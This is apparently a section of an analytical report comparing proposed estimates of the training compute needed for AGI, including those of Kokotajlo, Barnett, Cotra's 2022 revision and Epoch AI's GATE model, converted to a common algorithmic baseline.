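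## Proposals to lower or raise the figure

Most proposed alternatives to Davidson's training requirement of 1e36 FLOP are lower. They look further apart than they are, because some are measured in 2020 algorithms and others in 2023 or 2025 algorithms, and because several are for AI that can't do every cognitive task.

### Kokotajlo's 3e29

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote a story about how AI might develop up to 2026, with Cotra's framework and a median requirement of 3e29 FLOP in mind. When Epoch AI put Davidson's simulation online in 2023, he replaced its figure of 1e36 with 3e29 and suggested two other changes.

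Kokotajlo proposed doubling the returns to software research, from 1.25 to 2.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Davidson had halved the measured value because progress on today's narrow tasks might not carry over to AGI, but Kokotajlo thought the measured value fitted the evidence better. Later data support Kokotajlo's value. For software to improve 3x a year, research spending must grow 2.4x a year under Davidson's setting but only about 1.55x under Kokotajlo's.

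Kokotajlo's other change was to shrink the effective FLOP gap from four OOMs to two. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* notes that the gap has to fit between current AI and AI that can do every job, so a low requirement leaves little room for it. With a requirement of 3e29 FLOP and a gap of four OOMs, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks at 3e25 FLOP, barely more than GPT-4's training run. GPT-4 would then have been on the verge of adding around $10 trillion a year to the economy. A gap of two OOMs moves the 20% point to 3e27 FLOP. Davidson judges that 1e27 FLOP is too little for 20% of tasks. At this requirement, that would allow a gap of at most 2.5 OOMs, slightly wider than Kokotajlo's.

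With all three changes, the simulation automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and growth became explosive in mid-2028. Kokotajlo thought this was close enough to his story to use as its sequel.

Kokotajlo gave no new derivation for 3e29, which is 1.5 orders of magnitude below the median of Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis. Training runs are now large enough to test his figure. If physical compute has kept growing 5x a year and software 3x, the largest run at the end of 2026 will use about 1e30 effective FLOP. That is more than Kokotajlo's figure, and the models of late 2026 are not AGI, but the test isn't conclusive because no public compute estimate exists for those runs. Grok 4, at 1.4e28, is below his figure even if 3e29 is measured in 2020 algorithms, which would convert it to about 3e28.

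### Barnett's 1e32

In a 2023 forum discussion, Matthew Barnett gave a personal estimate of the training compute needed for transformative AI. It is centred on 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of about three OOMs, so the middle 80% runs from about 1e28 to 1e36. He started from the direct approach, which measures how well a model must imitate human text, and lowered its result by a few OOMs because he considers that result an upper bound.

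He gave this estimate in reply to a commenter who had objected to a different distribution, from a timelines model that Barnett had linked. The commenter read it as centred on about 1e35 FLOP, ten OOMs above GPT-4, and thought that was too high. Training a model mainly to imitate people seemed inefficient to the commenter, who expected developers to switch to something better. The commenter thought a more reasonable guess was two more jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which would put the requirement at around 2e29 FLOP.

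Barnett replied that the linked distribution was not his own view, and that his 1e32 counted effective FLOP, by which the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was closer to three OOMs than two. By that measure, 1e32 is about 2.3 such jumps beyond GPT-4, so he and the commenter nearly agreed on how many jumps remained. If each jump consists of two OOMs of physical compute and one of better algorithms, 2.3 jumps require a physical run of about 8e29 FLOP, only four times the commenter's figure. Most of the apparent difference comes from whether the figure includes better algorithms.

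Barnett's forecast was much later than his compute requirement might suggest. He initially gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030, while Davidson's simulation, with a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP, gives full automation a 28% chance. An order-of-magnitude difference in the requirement explains little of that gap. Barnett attributed it mainly to regulation, war and other delays that the simulation leaves out, and to the time needed to build capable robots. He later raised his probability to 5% and then to 18%.

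### Cotra's revision of 2022

Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She didn't publish a new median for the compute requirement, but several of her reasons imply a lower one.

The most important change was to the target. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in machine learning would be enough, since AI that sped up its own development many times over would soon lead to AI that could do the rest. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. Machine learning also seemed unusually suited to training on short tasks, so she lowered her estimate of the horizon length.

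She also came to doubt her main argument for long training horizons, that the first transformative models would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She now gave significant weight to a scenario in which developers simply scale up language models to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second. Her short-horizon hypothesis had assumed a median horizon of 32 seconds and came to 1e31 FLOP. A one-second horizon divides that by 32, giving about 3e29 FLOP, which is also Kokotajlo's figure.

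The Chinchilla results pointed to a higher figure instead. They suggested that training data should grow in direct proportion to model size, whereas her 2020 formula had it grow with model size to the power 0.8. A brain-sized model would then need about 20 data points per parameter instead of the two her formula gave, which raises 3e29 to about 3e30.

A discovery that makes training more efficient can raise or lower the estimated compute requirement, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. Cotra fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so a rule that calls for more data per parameter raises the requirement and pushes the forecast later. A forecaster who fixes the level of performance would lower the requirement, because a better split between model size and data reaches the same performance with less compute. The second approach seems better, since the aim is a model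 that can do the work, whatever its size.

Another commenter went further, arguing that animals can't easily get more data because they would have to live longer to collect it, so evolution may have produced brains that are too large for the little data they receive. An artificial network much smaller than a brain might then match it by training on more data. Someone replied that the smaller model would have to train for longer, so the total compute would be about the same. They also argued that a larger model learns faster from new data, which matters for any job that keeps changing.

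Animals offer a little evidence about how data needs grow with size. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares how long different species take to reach an early stage of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. Cats have about 250 million neurons in the cortex and take two weeks, while humans have 16.3 billion and take eight months. A 65-fold increase in neurons therefore goes with a 17-fold increase in time, a power of about 0.7. That is closer to Cotra's original 0.8 than to the roughly linear relationship the reviewer suggests. One infant milestone can't settle the question, but it gives no reason to raise her figure.

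Cotra corrected her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. The correction brings her forecast dates forward but doesn't change her estimate of the FLOP needed for AGI.

### A network with 1% of the brain's synapses

The same reviewer doubted the comparison between brains and neural networks altogether. It "honestly wouldn't surprise" the reviewer if a network could do what the brain does with 1% as many parameters as the cortex has synapses. Computers have less noise than neurons, process sequential steps faster, and can use backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter contributed to an error. A network of that size would have been within one order of magnitude of the largest models of the time.

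In Cotra's formula, a network 100 times smaller lowers the requirement by 3.6 orders of magnitude, the same as replacing her estimate of the brain's compute with Moravec's. Lowering Davidson's median by this amount gives about 2.5e32 FLOP.

The reviewer offered this as a possibility, without experimental evidence, so it is a better reason to widen the distribution downwards than to adopt a new median. The reviewer's three reasons are also hard to weigh. For example, faster sequential processing helps a model think for longer when it runs, which may save training compute without making the brain's parameter count irrelevant.

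A commenter on Cotra's update went lower still, estimating that a brain performs about 1e23 FLOP in 30 years and that GPT-3, trained with 3e23 FLOP, had perhaps a tenth of the brain's ability. If ability grew in proportion to compute, 3e24 FLOP would match the whole brain. Grok 4 used more than 100 times that much without reaching AGI, which rules out this simple calculation, though the commenter thought the brain learned more efficiently than networks did.

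### The case for a high figure

The strongest reason to keep a high requirement is that AGI has to do the hardest tasks as well as the average ones. The reviewer suggests picturing all intellectual work as a landscape, where area is the size of the market for a task and altitude is how difficult the task is for AI compared with people. AI rises over this landscape like a flood, an image from Moravec. Full automation means covering the highest peak, so AI's success at easier tasks, even ones with large markets, is weak evidence about the requirement.

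Some of the hardest tasks may need long-horizon training. Cotra's 2022 update lowered her estimate for transformative AI, but she still expected efficient learning of unfamiliar skills to come later than automated coding. She had seen little evidence in the previous two years that developers could train this ability with little compute. One system had learned to play video games from about two hours of experience each, but she thought a person would understand a game within a minute. Models have since learned to complete much longer tasks, so her observation is weaker evidence now. Even so, her update, the best-known downward revision, did not clearly lower the requirement for *every* cognitive task.

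A wide effective FLOP gap also implies a high requirement, as Davidson argued from models of 1e27 FLOP. If Grok 4, at 1.4e28 effective FLOP, also falls short of 20% of tasks, the requirement with 2022 algorithms is above 1e32 for a gap of four OOMs and above 1e36 for the gap of eight that the reviewer thinks possible. But nobody has a reliable measure of the share of tasks that AI can do, and the argument sets no lower limit for a forecaster who thinks current models are already past 20%.

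Trent Kannegieter's review of Davidson's report gives five reasons to expect longer timelines. One of them concerns the parallelisation penalty. Ten times as many researchers make research five times as fast at Davidson's value of 0.7, but only about 1.3 times as fast at 0.1, which accounts for the five-year delay in the best-guess run.

In Davidson's simulation, that delay is about as long as the one from raising the requirement by 2.5 OOMs, but it is not evidence that AGI takes more compute. Kannegieter's argument, if correct, is a reason to raise only the penalty, because raising the requirement too would count the same delay twice.

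### GATE's 1e36.5

Epoch AI's 2025 model *GATE* sets the requirement at 1e36.5 effective FLOP, or about 3e36, and lets users choose anything from 1e33 to 1e41. Epoch AI justifies the figure as a "rough central estimate" from Cotra's report, and the range reflects her distribution. Neither the figure nor the range depends on language-model results since 2020. Epoch AI doesn't explain why its central estimate is half an OOM above Davidson's, or about 1.5 OOMs above the rough median that Cotra's weights imply.

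The reference year causes a larger problem. *GATE* sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, so its effective FLOP are 2025 FLOP, but Cotra estimated her requirement for 2020 algorithms. At 3x a year, five years of software progress reduce the compute needed by a factor of 243. Without that adjustment, the model's largest training run at the start, 5e25 FLOP, is 10.8 OOMs short of full automation. Davidson's distance in July 2022 was 11.5 OOMs, so two and a half years of larger runs and better algorithms would have covered only 0.7 OOMs. Converting the requirement to 2025 algorithms would lower it to about 1.3e34 FLOP and the distance to 8.4 OOMs.

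Epoch AI handles the effective FLOP gap better. It sets the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest current run and the requirement, with a default of 0.55:

gap = 0.55 × (log₁₀ of the requirement − log₁₀ of the largest run)

The gap is 5.9 OOMs at the default requirement, 4.0 at 1e33 and 8.4 at 1e41. Because the gap shrinks too, users who lower the requirement can't accidentally imply that today's AI already does a fifth of the world's work, as they can in Davidson's simulation.

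Two other settings reduce the compute a developer must use. Longer thinking can replace up to 2.5 OOMs of training, which is within Davidson's range of one to three, so full automation can take a training run of about 1e34 effective FLOP. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025. With both at their limits, full automation takes a run of at least 1e30 physical FLOP. *GATE* can reach such numbers because it lets investment grow enormously. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that spending on compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its current share, and that even conservative settings produce enough effective compute to automate most tasks.

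Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed the model in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He doesn't discuss the training requirement. His main objection is that the model makes "fatal" assumptions, equivalent to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. The model's equation for automation supports this objection, because the share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute until it reaches 100% at the requirement. In the model, a larger training run then adds no new ability, though developers can run more copies.

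Greenblatt also found that the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median, and he couldn't tell which inputs caused the difference. The high compute requirement is an obvious possible cause, but lowering it wouldn't answer his objection, because the model would still leave out the speed-up he expects from superhuman AI researchers.

Epoch AI describes the model's results as conditional on its assumptions, not as Epoch AI's own forecasts, and considers the model more useful for general patterns than for specific numbers. The 1e36.5 figure therefore should not be read as Epoch AI's opinion of how much effective compute AGI would require.

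### Forecasts that start from task horizons

The AI Futures Project starts its forecasts from what AI systems can already do. In April 2025 it published the scenario *AI 2027*, with a forecast that extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete until AI could take over the coding at an AI company. The forecast extended this trend over calendar time, so it didn't require an estimate of the total compute for AGI.

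The project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from late 2025, uses compute again. It first estimates effective compute at each date by simulating AI progress as if AI gave researchers no help. It then matches these estimates to the release dates of the models METR has tested, to find how the time horizon has grown with effective compute. It extends that relationship to the horizon required for an "Automated Coder", an AI that can do all the coding. The central estimate of that horizon is roughly 130 years of human work. The effective compute at that point becomes the 100% mark on a curve of coding automation.

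Measurements of coding uplift, or how much faster AI makes programmers today, set the lower part of the curve. The model's builders acknowledge that they use task horizons only to set the compute for the Automated Coder, and that biological anchors could be used instead. They wanted to include an estimate based on biological anchors as a check but ran out of time.

The modellers still estimate a compute requirement, but they calculate it from horizon data and it covers only coding. The result now depends heavily on a guess about how the trend continues far beyond any measured task, rather than on a guess about the brain. In the formula by Ho and colleagues, Grok 4 has a horizon of 1.8 hours, and each OOM of effective compute makes the horizon about 4.2 times as long. A horizon of 130 years, at 2,000 hours a year, is about 17 doublings longer. If every doubling takes the same number of OOMs,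 starting from Grok 4's 1.4e28 effective FLOP, the requirement is about 3e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. That is more than Davidson's figure for all cognitive tasks. If each doubling takes 10% fewer OOMs than the one before, the requirement is about 1.5e32 FLOP. Both figures would be about eight times as high with software progress of 6x a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from the same data.

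The project's 2026 updates revise these inputs as new measurements arrive. The project also considers how fast AI companies' revenue is growing, which allows a forecast without any estimate of FLOP. If AI companies earn $100 billion a year and revenue triples annually, it would reach $50 trillion, roughly what the world pays its workers, in just under six years. This assumes that the trend holds while revenue grows 500-fold, and that revenue tracks the share of work AI does, which it won't if competition makes AI labour very cheap.

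### The figures side by side

The next table converts each stated or implied figure to its equivalent with 2022 algorithms, assuming algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year. It leaves out the AI Futures Project, which doesn't fix a figure in advance.

| Proposal | What the AI can do | Figure | Algorithms | With 2022 algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, main median | All cognitive tasks | 1e36 | 2020 | 1e35 |
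| Davidson, alternative median | All cognitive tasks | 1e31 | 2020 | 1e30 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | about 1e35 | 2020 | 1e34 |
| Cotra, 2022, scaled-up language model | Most AI research | 3e29 to 3e30 (implied) | 2020 | 3e28 to 3e29 |
| Kokotajlo | Transformative AI, entered as AGI | 3e29 | 2020 | 3e28 |
| Barnett | Transformative AI | 1e32 | 2023 | 3e32 |
| Reviewer, 1% of synapses | All cognitive tasks | 2.5e32 (implied) | 2020 | 3e31 |
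| *GATE* | All tasks in the economy | 3e36 | 2025, as labelled | 9e37 |

Davidson's and Barnett's published estimates differ by four orders of magnitude (OOMs). Three years of software progress account for 1.4 OOMs of the gap, and Davidson's allowance for AGI being harder than transformative AI accounts for another one. That leaves only 1.6 OOMs of disagreement about evidence, which is about half of Barnett's standard deviation.

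Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree mostly about evidence. Changing the target explains one of the 6.5 OOMs between them, and the rest comes from disagreement about how long the training horizon must be and how much compute a brain-like model needs. The reviewer's 1% is also purely a claim about evidence, and experiments could test it by measuring how small a network can be and still do a given job.

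Cotra's 2022 revision rests partly on evidence and partly on a change in what she is estimating. The evidence is about whether short horizons are enough for coding, which she claims they are, and the change moves the target from most remote work to AI research. Someone can accept both and still think that automating every cognitive task takes 1e36 FLOP. *GATE* differs from Davidson because of its label and its broader definition, which doesn't separate manual from cognitive work. Its higher figure isn't based on new evidence about AI.

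Whether a figure is for automating AI research or all cognitive tasks matters most when someone takes it from another source and enters it in Davidson's simulation. The simulation has a separate, slightly lower requirement for AI research, tied to the one for the whole economy. Entering the compute needed to automate AI research as the requirement for all cognitive tasks makes the work of managers, doctors and lawyers as easy to automate as programming, and brings full automation forward by about two years for each order of magnitude between the two requirements.
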